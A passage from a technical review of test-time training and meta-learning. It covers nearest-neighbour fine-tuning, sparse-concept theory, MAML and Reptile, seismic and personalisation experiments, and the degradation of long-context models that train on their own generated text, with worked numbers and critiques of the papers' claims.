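where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that controls how much the method values relevance over variety. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the closest passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the input. Choosing it lowers σ² from 1 to 0.37, and choosing an identical copy as well lowers it only to 0.36. A passage with a similarity of just 0.5, but unrelated to the first, would lower it to 0.12.

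Training a small GPT-2 on 50 nearest neighbours lowered its bits per byte on the Pile to 78.3 per cent of the original value, and SIFT lowered it to 73.5 per cent. The difference was much larger for research grant abstracts, where the figures were 84.9 per cent with nearest neighbours and 53.8 per cent with SIFT.

Training 50 times on the single closest passage raised the overall score to 133.3 per cent and made the model worse on ten of 13 kinds of text. On program code, however, it nearly halved the bits per byte. Programmers often copy code between projects, so one close match may contain much of the file the model has to predict. That would explain part of the large gains on GitHub.

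### Too many concepts for one model

GPT-2 benefits from code because it never saw that code in training, but this doesn't explain why a model should gain from revisiting its own training data to answer a familiar kind of question. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) argues that even large models lack the capacity to be accurate about everything at once. The update lets a model give up some accuracy elsewhere and specialise in what the current input needs.

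Their account relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal signals. If "striped" is a direction, the more striped a picture is, the further its signals lie along it. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

In a network with two internal signals, "striped" could be the direction (1, 0) and "furry" the direction (0, 1). A third concept, "on grass", has to share the same two signals, say at (0.7, 0.7), so a picture with grass but no stripes or fur will look partly striped and partly furry. A classifier for all pictures has to compromise between the concepts each signal can indicate. A classifier trained only on indoor pictures can avoid this compromise, because in those pictures the first signal indicates only stripes.

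Nobody can observe the true concepts, so Hübotter and colleagues approximated them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a dense list of signals into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then approximately rebuilds the original from it. Theirs turned the 512 signals from CLIP, a pretrained image network, into 4,096 candidate concepts with 16 active at a time. The rebuilt signals lacked some of the original information, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 78.3 per cent to 71.3 per cent.

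Each test photograph had its own linear classifier, trained on the 50 nearest training photographs. The neighbours' concepts were about equally similar whether the search used concepts or the dense signals. Around 180 concepts were active somewhere in a typical neighbourhood, but a classifier limited to about 40 of them matched the 72.6 per cent accuracy of one trained on the dense signals.

Accuracy depended on the choice of concepts. The best 40 concepts left out about five of the test photograph's own 16, and keeping only the photograph's 16 lowered accuracy to 71.5 per cent.

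Hübotter and colleagues also infer that ordinary test-time training relies on few concepts even when nothing forces it to, because the classifier limited to about 40 concepts agreed with the unrestricted one on 89 per cent of photographs. But local training gained only 1.3 points over the global classifier, so two models that disagree on 11 per cent of photographs could still have learned different things from the update. In the published abstract, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) call their results strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. That claim seems too strong, since a sparse autoencoder is built to find a sparse linear description.

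### A local bound and a global error

For the theory, they replace classification with the prediction of a single number. Let s be the number of concepts active in an input, d₁ the number of concepts in total, d₂ the number of internal signals, k the number of neighbours and σ² the variance of the noise in the training answers (a different σ² from SIFT's). If a few concepts suffice for the whole neighbourhood, and the update finds a solution that uses few concepts, then with high probability

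squared error of the locally trained model ≤ constant × σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

The factor s log(d₁/s) reflects how hard it is to identify the few concepts that matter. With s = 16 and d₁ = 4,096, log(256) is about 5.55 and the factor is about 88.7. Without its constant, the expression is about 1.77σ² at k = 50 and 0.18σ² at k = 500. Doubling the number of concepts to 8,192 raises both values by only an eighth, because d₁ appears inside the logarithm.

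These values do not predict the error on ImageNet, because the omitted constant could be large and grows when the neighbours' concepts are hard to tell apart. Using the 40 concepts that the classifiers needed, instead of the 16 active in each photograph, raises the expression at k = 50 to 3.70σ².

A developer also cannot keep reducing the error by adding neighbours. The bound holds only while k, the number of neighbours, is small enough that the neighbours together involve few concepts. The full version of the bound adds terms for the error when they involve more. For example, the 500 nearest neighbours of a zebra photograph may include pictures of horses, striped sofas and empty savannah.

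The second result concerns one model trained on everything. Hübotter and colleagues construct a simple world of d₁ neighbourhoods, each with a single concept of its own. The network represents each concept as a random direction among d₂ signals, the correct answer is always 1, and there is no noise. The average squared error of the best global linear model is then

1 − d₂/d₁

With 512 signals and 4,096 concepts, the global model's error is 0.875, barely better than the error of 1 for a model that always answers 0. A local model has only one concept to fit and gets the answer exactly right.

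The smallest case, with one signal and two concepts, shows why. Each concept is represented as +1 or −1, and the model can only multiply the signal by a weight. If both concepts have the same sign, one weight gives the right answer for both. If they have opposite signs, any weight that helps one hurts the other, and the best weight is 0, with an error of 1. Each case happens half the time, so the average error is 0.5, which is 1 − 1/2.

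Letting the model add a constant to its output would fix this particular world, because the model would then always predict 1. The fix doesn't work for global models in general, because the same derivation gives the same error when the correct answers are a random mix of 1 and −1, where a constant barely helps.

Still, the directions in a trained network aren't random, so 0.875 doesn't measure how badly a real global model does. On ImageNet, the global classifier was only about one point less accurate than the local ones.

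### Larger models and more data

If test-time training helps because models lack capacity, larger models should gain less. Hübotter and colleagues tested this in three settings. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained networks with between 280 and about 86,000 parameters and updated only the last layer on each test digit's neighbours. Updating every layer gave nearly the same error rates. For ImageNet, they kept CLIP fixed and varied the size of the classifier on top of it from about 0.4 to 6 million parameters. For the Pile, they used the Qwen2.5 language models and updated a LoRA adapter on 50 neighbours.

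In all three, test-time training beat the unadapted model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. On the Pile, however, the unadapted models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while only those up to 7 billion, the most that fitted on the graphics card, received the update. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the gain disappears in larger models.

Some of the shrinkage would occur under almost any theory, because a better model has fewer errors left to correct. The settings listed for the language experiments also include a single learning rate and adapter rank for all model sizes, which may suit some sizes better than others. Qwen2.5's training corpus isn't public, so it is unclear how much of the Pile it includes.

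Other results fit the idea that a test-time update can substitute for a larger model. In *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on neighbours chosen by SIFT, predicted the Pile better than unadapted versions of Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 27 billion. The larger models had no access to the collection that the neighbours came from, so the result compares whole systems, not just models.

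Hübotter and colleagues also trained many specialised MNIST classifiers in advance, each on one group of similar digits, and sent each test digit to the nearest one. As they added specialists, accuracy approached that of test-time training, with no update at test time. On familiar data, the benefit seems to come from specialisation, which can happen before the input arrives.

More data had the opposite effect to larger models. Hübotter and colleagues kept the model fixed and used between 1 and 100 per cent of the training images in MNIST and ImageNet. Test-time training was always ahead, and its lead tended to widen slightly with more data. A larger collection contains closer neighbours, and Hardt and Sun found that the distance to the nearest passage kept falling as their index grew. The extra images came from the same source as the test images, unlike the synthetic puzzles that did not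 help NVARC.

An intermediate number of neighbours worked best on ImageNet, because the classifier learned from noise with too few and had to fit irrelevant concepts with too many. A linear classifier on the original signals did best with about 600 neighbours, while classifiers with an extra layer needed about 100, so a good setting for one model may not suit another.

Adaptation also raised the average loss on ImageNet, although accuracy does not show this, because the adapted classifiers gave the correct label less probability than the global one did on photographs that both got wrong. On photographs that at least one of them got right, adaptation lowered the loss. A user who needs reliable probabilities might therefore prefer the unadapted model.

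### Ten local classifiers on the whole test set

Hübotter and colleagues then checked what happens when a locally trained classifier leaves its neighbourhood. They picked ten at random and used each one, without further training, on the entire test set. The table compares this with the usual procedure, in which each test image gets its own classifier:

| Accuracy (%) | Global classifier | Local, on its own test image | Local, on its training neighbours | Ten local classifiers, on the whole test set |
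|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.57 | 99.01 | 100.00 | 36.38 |
| ImageNet | 78.33 | 79.39 | 95.19 | 77.04 |

On MNIST, the update removed nearly a third of the errors when each classifier classified only the digit it was made for. On other digits, the same classifiers were wrong almost two thirds of the time. All the digits came from the same collection, so there was no distribution shift. If a developer forgot to reset the weights, the model would probably misclassify the next digit.

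The drop on ImageNet was only 1.3 points, probably because of the number of classes. The neighbours of a handwritten 4 are mostly 4s with perhaps some 9s, so a classifier can label them all correctly by nearly always answering 4 or 9, which ruins it for the other eight digits. The neighbours of a zebra photograph come from a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and training on them should have little effect on how the classifier tells a teapot from a jug. The two experiments also used different numbers of neighbours and training steps, which could have contributed.

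### Inputs with no close neighbours

The theory of specialisation applies to in-distribution data. It assumes that the collection contains inputs that share the test input's few active concepts and whose answers follow the same rule. Without such inputs, the theory does not predict whether the update will help. Hübotter and colleagues note that test-time training may learn slowly or not at all if their assumptions fail or the answers are very noisy.

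The search doesn't fail visibly in such a case. The program still returns 50 passages, the nearest it has, and the model trains on them. SIFT offers some protection because its uncertainty stays high when the collection holds nothing relevant. In its adaptive version, training stops before step n if

σₙ > 1/(αn)

where σₙ is the uncertainty after n steps, as a standard deviation, and α sets how much gain each step has to bring. With α = 0.1, a model whose uncertainty stays at 0.9 stops before step 12, and one whose uncertainty has fallen to 0.3 continues until just before step 34. On the Pile, this uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's error after the update, so it is a rough guide to individual inputs.

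The uncertainty estimate uses only the inputs, so it can't detect concept shift. If a court overturned a rule last week, the closest passages in the collection would still state the old rule. The estimated uncertainty would be low, and training on those passages would make the model more confident in an answer that is now wrong. A larger collection of old documents wouldn't help, because its even closer matches would also state the old rule.

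*Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-Context Learners* addresses distribution shift by analysing simplified transformers that take a single gradient step on the examples in their prompt. It relates the benefit of that step to how well the pretraining distribution aligns with the new task. Unlike nearest-neighbour methods, which have to search for their training examples, these models are given examples of the new task.

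### Needing less adaptation or adapting better

A larger model's smaller gain on familiar data means that it needs adaptation less, but doesn't show whether its adaptation would work better or worse on unfamiliar data.

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of Hardt and Sun's experiment with 20 neighbours, and their results help to separate size from familiarity. The two GPT-2 models had not been trained on the Pile, while GPT-Neo had been trained on all of it. The fourth model is a small Qwen model trained for reasoning, whose corpus is unknown. The table gives bits per byte after the update as a percentage of the value before it, so anything above 100 means that the model got worse:

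| Text | GPT-2, 117 million | GPT-2, 774 million | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 51 | 27 | 73 | Not tested |
| European Parliament | 68 | 65 | 113 | No result |
| Mathematics problems | 75 | 72 | 101 | 78 |

The larger of the two GPT-2 models gained more on all three kinds of text. This reverses the trend in Hübotter and colleagues' study, probably because these kinds of text were in the collection but new to the models. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* also reports that larger models tend to learn faster at test time. A larger model may therefore learn better from relevant data, even though it has less to gain on material it already knows.

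GPT-Neo gained much less and sometimes got worse, but the slightly larger Qwen model gained 22 per cent on mathematics, so size alone can't explain the difference. GPT-Neo had already learned from the neighbours it was given, while Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model's later training on reasoning may have moved it away from this kind of text.

The loss of 13 per cent on parliamentary text is less certain than the other results. It comes from only 31 test documents, and Hardt and Sun found a loss of 1 per cent with 50 neighbours. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences to their smaller number of neighbours, but it isn't obvious why training on fewer neighbours should do more damage. They also appear to have searched only one of the index's 30 parts, which would have made the neighbours less relevant.

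"Out-of-distribution" text can therefore be either unfamiliar to the model but common in the collection, or missing from both the training corpus and the collection. Program code was unfamiliar to GPT-2, but the collection contained a lot of it, and the update made up for what the model had missed in training. None of these studies measured how the gain changes with model size when the text is missing from both. Researchers could test this by removing all legal documents from the corpus and the collection, training models of several sizes on the remaining corpus, and comparing each model's predictions of court opinions before and after the update.

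## Seismic signals and user preferences: adaptation learned across tasks

Most methods so far add a test-time update to a conventionally trained model, whereas meta-learning makes the update part of training. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, found that earthquake detectors trained this way adapt faster from a few labelled recordings, especially when the networks are small. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tried to learn across many users how to personalise a language model, but the result was no better than the instruction they started with.

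### The inner and outer loops

In MAML, each training task has two sets of labelled examples, a support set S and a query set Q. For task i, with inner learning rate α and outer learning rate β, the two loops are

θ_i = θ_0 − α∇L_i(θ_0; S_i)

θ_0 ← θ_0 − β∇Σ L_i(θ_i; Q_i)

The inner loop takes its step on the support set, and the outer loop evaluates the result on the query set, which the inner loop didn't use.

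Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two tasks. The first task's loss is w²/2 and the second's is 9(w − 10)²/2, so their best weights are 0 and 10, and the second loss is much steeper. Support and query examples give the same loss here. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at w = 9. With α = 0.1, one inner step covers nine tenths of the distance to the best weight in the second task, but only one tenth in the first. MAML therefore starts close to the first task's best weight, at w = 1:

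| Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 9, from ordinary training | 45 | 32.85 |
| 1, from MAML | 365 | 4.05 |

MAML's outer gradient requires second derivatives, because changing θ_0 also changes the gradient in the inner step. Second derivatives take a lot of computation and can make training unstable. First-order MAML (FOMAML) leaves them out and applies the query gradient at θ_i directly to θ_0. In the example, FOMAML settles at w = 5.

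Reptile doesn't need a separate query loss. It takes several ordinary steps on a task and then moves the starting weights part of the way to where those steps ended:

θ_0 ← θ_0 + β(θ_i − θ_0)

With five inner steps, Reptile settles at about w = 7.1 in the example, so both shortcuts end up between ordinary training and full MAML. Myren and colleagues used both shortcuts, averaging over five tasks in each outer step.

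### Earthquakes buried in noise

The networks had to decide whether a five-second seismic recording contains an event, such as an earthquake, or only noise. The researchers built a collection of tasks called SeisTask with a program that simulates waves travelling through the ground. The program has five settings, including the shape of the initial pulse and the number of layers in the ground, each with three levels. Each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations is one task. A task contains 210 simulated signals, mixed with real noise that has five times their power, and 210 recordings of noise alone.

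To create a distribution shift, Myren and colleagues trained separate networks on each task and measured how similar the networks' internal signals were. They grouped similar tasks, held out one group of 102 tasks for testing, and kept the other 141 tasks for training and validation. A second test, OOD-STEAD, has 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings, and each task covers a different range of signal-to-noise ratios. This was the larger shift because the networks had trained only on simulated signals.

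Each network trained for up to 20 rounds on 1, 5, 10 or 50 labelled examples per class from a test task. This is test-time training on a task's own examples, as in the ARC puzzles. Myren and colleagues compared the meta-learned networks with ordinary networks trained on the same amount of data, pooled across tasks, and then fine-tuned in the same way. They also trained networks from scratch on each test task.

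| Comparison | SeisTask test tasks | OOD-STEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adaptation | Quickly reached their best accuracy | Quickly reached a good accuracy, then improved slowly |
| Meta-learning against ordinary training with fine-tuning | Depended on the data and network size | Meta-learning as good or better in nearly every setting |
| Both against training from scratch | Usually better | Better with little earlier training data and at least 5 examples per class, worse with a lot of earlier training data |

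Meta-learning helped most when the networks were small or had few examples. With more fine-tuning data and larger networks, the methods became about equally accurate. Reptile did as well as FOMAML or better in most settings, but not all, and it could take five gradient steps per round while FOMAML took one.

Myren and colleagues compared the networks by the best accuracy each reached during fine-tuning. This favours ordinary training, which sometimes outperformed meta-learning and then got worse from overfitting. A seismologist with one labelled example per class has no spare examples for checking when to stop, so meta-learning's practical advantage may be larger than the best accuracies suggest.

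The comparison with training from scratch has the opposite problem, because the networks trained from scratch received more labelled data from the test task whenever the adapted networks received more earlier training data. At the largest setting, the networks trained from scratch had 150 examples per class for training and validation, while the adapted networks had at most 50. The networks trained from scratch did better there, but this does not establish that networks with more earlier training become "dug-in" and need more examples to learn a very different distribution, as Myren and colleagues suggest.

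It is also uncertain whether the advantage of meta-learning disappears in larger models, since the four networks had only 389 to 274,017 parameters. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025) used first-order MAML in language models with 11 to 570 million parameters and found the reverse on languages with fine-tuning data. After full fine-tuning, meta-learning lowered the smallest model's score for finding names in text by 3.0 per cent but raised the largest model's by 4.8 per cent.

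### When varied training tasks help

Myren and colleagues also varied how often the networks trained on each task. Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance of being chosen, while diverse sampling gave more weight to unusual tasks, using a tree in which similar tasks share a branch. A task's weight was 2^(−k), where k is the number of times the tree splits between the root and that task. If one task has a branch to itself and two similar tasks share the other branch, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

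Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the SeisTask test tasks, where it had shifted training towards tasks less similar to the test tasks, and raised accuracy on OOD-STEAD, where it had shifted training towards more similar ones. Myren and colleagues conclude that similarity to the test tasks matters and that diversity alone does not produce more general models.

The opposite effects are good evidence against a general benefit from diversity. The evidence that similarity matters is weaker, because it comes from only two ways of sampling and two test collections. Diverse sampling also changed the validation tasks, which determined when training stopped. The similarity measure is also imperfect, since OOD-STEAD scored as moderately similar to SeisTask even though the networks adapted more slowly to OOD-STEAD.

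A developer would also have trouble using the measure to choose training tasks. It requires networks trained on labelled data from the test tasks, and someone with that much labelled data may not need meta-learning.

### One instruction for every user

Byrne and colleagues treated each user of a language model as a task. Their method, MUSE, uses a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and never changes its weights. The model reads up to 24 labelled items from a user's history and writes a persona with a short summary of the user's preferences, up to six examples and up to six rules. MUSE then puts this persona in front of each question about the user.

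MUSE meta-learns only the instruction for writing personas, a single instruction shared by all users. Writing a persona corresponds to the inner loop. In the outer loop, the program tries an instruction on four users at a time, shows the language model the resulting mistakes and asks it to write a better instruction. If the new instruction does no worse on those users, the program scores it on 30 validation users. The final instruction is the one with the best validation score.

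They trained MUSE on 40 users and tested it on 200 others, with one question per user on each of two tasks. One task was to predict which of 15 categories the user would assign to a news article, and the other was to predict the user's rating of a product from 1 to 5. These are the results, with the average rating error measured in points on that scale:

| Method | News categories, accuracy (%) | Ratings, average error |
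|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 64.5 | 0.500 |
| Persona from another user's history | 66.5 | 0.565 |
| PAG, with a fixed persona instruction | 74.5 | 0.450 |
| PersonaLink, which refines its personas | 75.5 | 0.425 |
| MUSE | 76.5 | 0.425 |
| MUSE's original hand-written instruction | 77.5 | 0.400 |
| MUSE trained on mismatched histories | 74.0 | 0.425 |
| 20 relevant items from the user's history in the prompt | 79.0 | 0.250 |

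The hand-written instruction did slightly better than the one MUSE developed from it. When training users were given mismatched personas, each drawn from someone else's history, the resulting instruction worked about as well on new users. None of these differences was statistically significant. But with only 200 questions, the 95 per cent interval for news runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 4.5, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

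Putting 20 past items in the prompt did significantly better than MUSE on ratings. Byrne and colleagues attribute this to a short persona losing the fine detail of how a user rates. A rule such as "this user is strict" isn't precise enough to predict whether the user will give a decent kettle three stars or four.

### Why the instruction did not improve

Byrne and colleagues attribute the failure to "meta-objective collapse". When they recalculated MUSE's validation score after swapping the users' histories, accuracy on news fell only from 83.3 to 80.0 per cent. If the score hardly depends on whose history the model reads, optimising it in the outer loop does little to select instructions that use that history well. They think this happens because the objective averages over a population and provides no checkable signal for the individual case. They argue that successful test-time methods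 have such a signal, for example whether a program passes its tests.

The evidence for collapse is weak. The recalculation used two questions for each of 30 users, so the drop of 3.3 points is two answers out of 60, and the interval runs from −5.0 to +11.7 points. On the 200 test users, personas built from another user's history did much worse than PAG's personas built from the user's own. Using the right history therefore affects the score, at least with PAG's instruction.

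Averaging can't be the whole explanation either, because MAML's outer loop also adds up losses from many tasks. MUSE scores each user's predictions against that user's own labels before averaging the scores. *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) similarly scores each adapted model on its own task in the outer loop, using a known answer or an automatic checker.

A more convincing difference is in the inner loop, where the seismic networks reduce their error on a new task's labelled examples, but MUSE writes a persona in one pass and never tests it on the new user's history. MUSE could hold back some labelled items and revise the persona if it predicted them badly, much as Akyürek and colleagues held out solved examples of a puzzle. Byrne and colleagues themselves suggest a checkable reward for each user, which would be a step towards this.

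The search may also have had little room to improve on the original instruction, which already asked for stable preferences, general rules and representative examples. For 80 per cent of the users in the news test, the prediction was right with all three MUSE instructions or wrong with all three. Validation scores were a poor guide to results for the other 20 per cent. The version with the highest validation score, 87.2 per cent, scored 75.5 per cent on the test users, in the middle of the nine versions compared.

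### From prompts to weights

MUSE changes prompts rather than weights, so it is not test-time training, and its failure doesn't show whether gradient steps on a user's history would help. An adapter might retain details of a user's ratings that a 600-character summary leaves out.

The controls do carry over. An outer loop rewards anything that raises the score after adaptation, even if it has nothing to do with the task's examples. A developer of a meta-learned TTT method can check for this by running the same update from ordinary starting weights, and by adapting the model to another task's examples. If the second test gives the same score, the method isn't learning anything specific from the examples. Schwoebel and colleagues trained on wrong answers for a similar purpose.

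Cai, Li and colleagues show that an objective combined over many users can still produce useful adaptation when weights change. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), they meta-learn a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a user will prefer. For user i, the score of answer y to question x is

r_i(x, y) = Σ w_(i,k) φ_k(x, y)

All users share the scoring functions φ_k, and the weight w_(i,k) determines how much φ_k matters to user i. The inner loop changes only the user's weights, while the outer loop improves both the starting weights and the scoring functions. The outer loss combines many users and gives more influence to users whose preferences are hard to learn. Cai and colleagues report better predictions for new users than with earlier methods.

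*FSPO* (2025) falls between the two approaches. It trains a model's weights across many users, then adapts to a new user through examples in the prompt.

Changing weights has its own risk, because a handful of examples may not represent a user's preferences. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, meta-learn a starting adapter and penalise updates that move far from it. The strength of the penalty is

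γ = (1 + aH)/K

where K is the number of examples from the new domain, H is the model's uncertainty about them on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is a constant. With a = 1 and H = 0.5, the penalty strength is 0.75 for two examples and 0.075 for 20. They report that their method cut the drop in performance on new domains by 47.9 per cent compared with the best rival. The method also uses a written user profile and learned information about the domain, so the update can't take all the credit.

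### More tasks, more varied tasks or closer tasks

A simple case separates the three options. Suppose tasks differ only in their best value for one weight and all have equally steep losses. Training then settles at the average of the best values in its T training tasks. Let these values have mean μ_P and variance σ_P², and let the new tasks' best values have mean μ_Q and variance σ_Q². The expected squared distance from the starting weight to a new task's best value is

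σ_P²/T + (μ_P − μ_Q)² + σ_Q²

With both variances at 4, a gap of 3 between the means, and four training tasks, this is 1 + 9 + 4 = 14. Using 40 tasks lowers it only to 13.1, while halving the gap lowers it to 7.25. More varied tasks increase σ_P², so they help only if they also move μ_P closer to μ_Q.

A real network can also learn what tasks have in common by training on more of them. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) analyses tasks whose data have d dimensions but whose classes differ only along k shared directions. After enough training tasks, the number of examples needed for a new task grows with k instead of d. If k is 10 and d is 1,000, the new task needs roughly a hundredth as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A new task whose classes differ along some other direction would not get this benefit.

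Myren and colleagues varied the amount of data in each training task, not the number of tasks. More recordings of one kind of pulse give a network no examples of another kind. Byrne and colleagues varied the number of training users, and accuracy on news was 74.0 per cent with 10 users, 77.5 with 20 and 75.5 with 40. Their main run, also with 40 users, scored 76.5, so there is no clear trend, though 40 is still a small number of users.

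Studies of in-context learning have tested the effect of the number of training tasks more directly. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on 10 tasks memorised them and got worse at new ones, while a model trained on 100 improved on new tasks throughout training. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the total at 1.2 million training prompts and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192, which narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks. Both papers use simple mathematical tasks, and their models don't change their weights at test time.

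Both papers use "task diversity" to mean the number of tasks, so they seem to contradict research on how varied the tasks are. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) reports that repeating a limited range of tasks worked about as well as uniform sampling, and that methods for increasing variety didn't significantly improve performance and sometimes reduced it. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) reports that the effect depends on the method and the data. MAML and Reptile often did better with less variety, while several methods that compare examples instead of taking gradient steps did better with more.

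Of the two main studies, only the seismic one tested closer tasks. Byrne and colleagues drew their training and test users from the same benchmark and didn't vary how similar the two groups were. In *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025) brought training closer to use in another way. Their classifier has to learn from people who make labelling mistakes, so they added artificial mistakes to the correctly labelled training tasks. They describe this step as critical, which suggests that the conditions of a task can matter as well as its subject.

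Theory offers less guidance on closeness. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, bound the gap between a meta-learner's results on its training tasks and on new ones. The bounds depend on the number of tasks, the data per task and how closely the tasks are related, but they assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In the simple case above, that assumption makes μ_P equal to μ_Q and removes the term that mattered most.

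SeisTask could help separate the three effects, because researchers know the simulator settings behind every task. They could train on 20, 50 or 100 tasks while keeping the total number of recordings and the average similarity to the test tasks constant. They could then vary similarity while keeping the number of tasks fixed.

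## Long text streams: models that train on their own output

The seismic networks adapted for a few rounds on a handful of recordings, but a language model working through a book can keep updating for as long as the text lasts. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use such updates as a memory for text the model can no longer see. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, found that models of three sizes got worse at predicting human writing when they also trained on text they had generated.

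### Storing a document in the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a standard transformer, full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A sliding window compares each new token with only the most recent ones, in this case about 8,000. This keeps the computation per token constant, but the model loses any text that has left the window.

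TTT-E2E, the method of Tandon and colleagues, combines a sliding window with weight updates. The model predicts each token of the input, and after every chunk of 1,024 tokens it takes one gradient step on its prediction errors. The updates change only one feed-forward layer in each block of the last quarter of the network. A second feed-forward layer in each of those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training.

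The starting weights W_0 come from meta-learning, which here minimises

the average over chunks i of L_i(W_(i−1))

where L_i is the prediction loss on chunk i and W_(i−1) are the weights after the updates on all earlier chunks. Ordinary training would minimise the average of L_i(W_0), as if the weights never changed. In a toy version without any attention, updates from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, while updates from meta-learned ones brought the model almost level with full attention.

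In the main experiment, a TTT-E2E model with three billion parameters had a lower loss than full attention, by a margin that stayed about the same as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. Two popular designs with a fixed-size memory, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse by comparison as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E also processed its input 2.7 times faster than full attention. However, it took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens.

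Most of TTT-E2E's lead comes from tokens near the start of the text, and some of it exists before the first update. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to limited model capacity, as in the work on nearest neighbours, since TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the next chunk. The lead therefore doesn't come only from what the model stores as it reads.

The model also stores too little detail for exact recall. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, full attention retrieved it 99 per cent of the time, TTT-E2E 6 per cent, and a sliding window without updates 7 per cent.

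TTT-E2E treats generated text like any other text, so once the model has produced 1,024 tokens, it trains on them. Tandon and colleagues tested this by giving the model about 8,000 tokens of a book and letting it generate another 8,000. A separate language model scored the result as more predictable than text from full attention, and about 20 samples looked reasonable. The researchers call this evaluation limited, and it turned out to be too short to reveal the problem with training on generated text.

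### Measuring the harm

Luo and colleagues ran streams of 128 chunks. Each stream began with eight chunks from a book, and the model then generated 105 chunks. At 15 points during the stream, they paused it and measured the model's loss on a later passage of the same book, then restored the previous state so that the test couldn't influence what followed.

They ran each stream in two ways. In the first, the model kept its update after every generated chunk. In the second, it discarded those updates, although the generated text still passed through its attention window. Their measure of harm is

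H = (last loss − first loss, updates kept) − (last loss − first loss, updates discarded)

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token, and its unit is the nat. For the smallest model, the loss rose from 3.35 to 6.39 with updates kept and from 3.35 to 3.38 with updates discarded, so H is 3.01. Since e^3.01 is about 20, the updates made the correct token about 20 times less probable, on a geometric average. The table also includes an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, at two learning rates:

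| Model | H (nats) | Correct token less probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E, 125 million parameters | +3.01 | 20 |
| TTT-E2E, 760 million | +6.00 | 403 |
| TTT-E2E, 3 billion | +0.40 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning rate 0.0001 | +1.231 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning rate 0.00001 | +0.026 | 1.03 |

The 760-million-parameter model started with a loss of 2.79, equivalent to choosing evenly among 16 tokens. It ended at 8.94, equivalent to choosing among about 7,600. Keeping the updates made little difference over the first 16,000 tokens, the length that Tandon and colleagues had tested.

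A larger model is not reliably safer. The harm doubled from the smallest model to the middle one, then fell sharply in the largest, which has three billion parameters. Luo and colleagues warn against treating this as a scaling law, partly because they trained the two smaller models themselves and took the largest from Tandon and colleagues. The choice of books also matters. In a separate experiment with other books, the order of the two smaller models reversed, with a final gap of 3.18 nats for the smallest and 1.26 for the middle one.

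The Qwen model had no meta-learned starting point. Luo and colleagues updated some existing weights in its last four layers with Adam, a standard optimiser. At the higher learning rate, training on its own text raised its loss by 1.231 nats, while training on real text lowered it by 0.168. The update rule therefore works, and the harm isn't limited to TTT-E2E.

At the lower rate, the model showed no clear harm and still gained 0.139 nats from real text. But the gains come from only two adapted states with four books each, and the harm builds up gradually, so a lower rate might only postpone it beyond the end of the test. In the smallest TTT-E2E model, shrinking every update to a sixteenth of its size still left a third of the harm and removed more than half of the benefit from real text.

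### Why the text gets worse

Training on generated text does not have to change a model on average. If the model draws a token x with probability p(x) and takes a small step to make x more likely, the average direction of the step is

Σ p(x)∇ln p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A rare token seldom comes up, but when it does, the step in its favour is large enough to compensate.

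But language models usually don't sample this way. Luo and colleagues followed the common practice of sampling only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 95 per cent. If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.60, "a" 0.37 and "zebra" 0.03, it never generates "zebra", so every update favours the other two words and makes "zebra" even less likely.

Sampling from all the tokens reduced the final gap for the smallest model from 3.01 to 1.45 nats, but the gap was still widening at the end. Random drift can evidently start the decline too. By the end of an ordinary stream, the model generated almost nothing but repetition.

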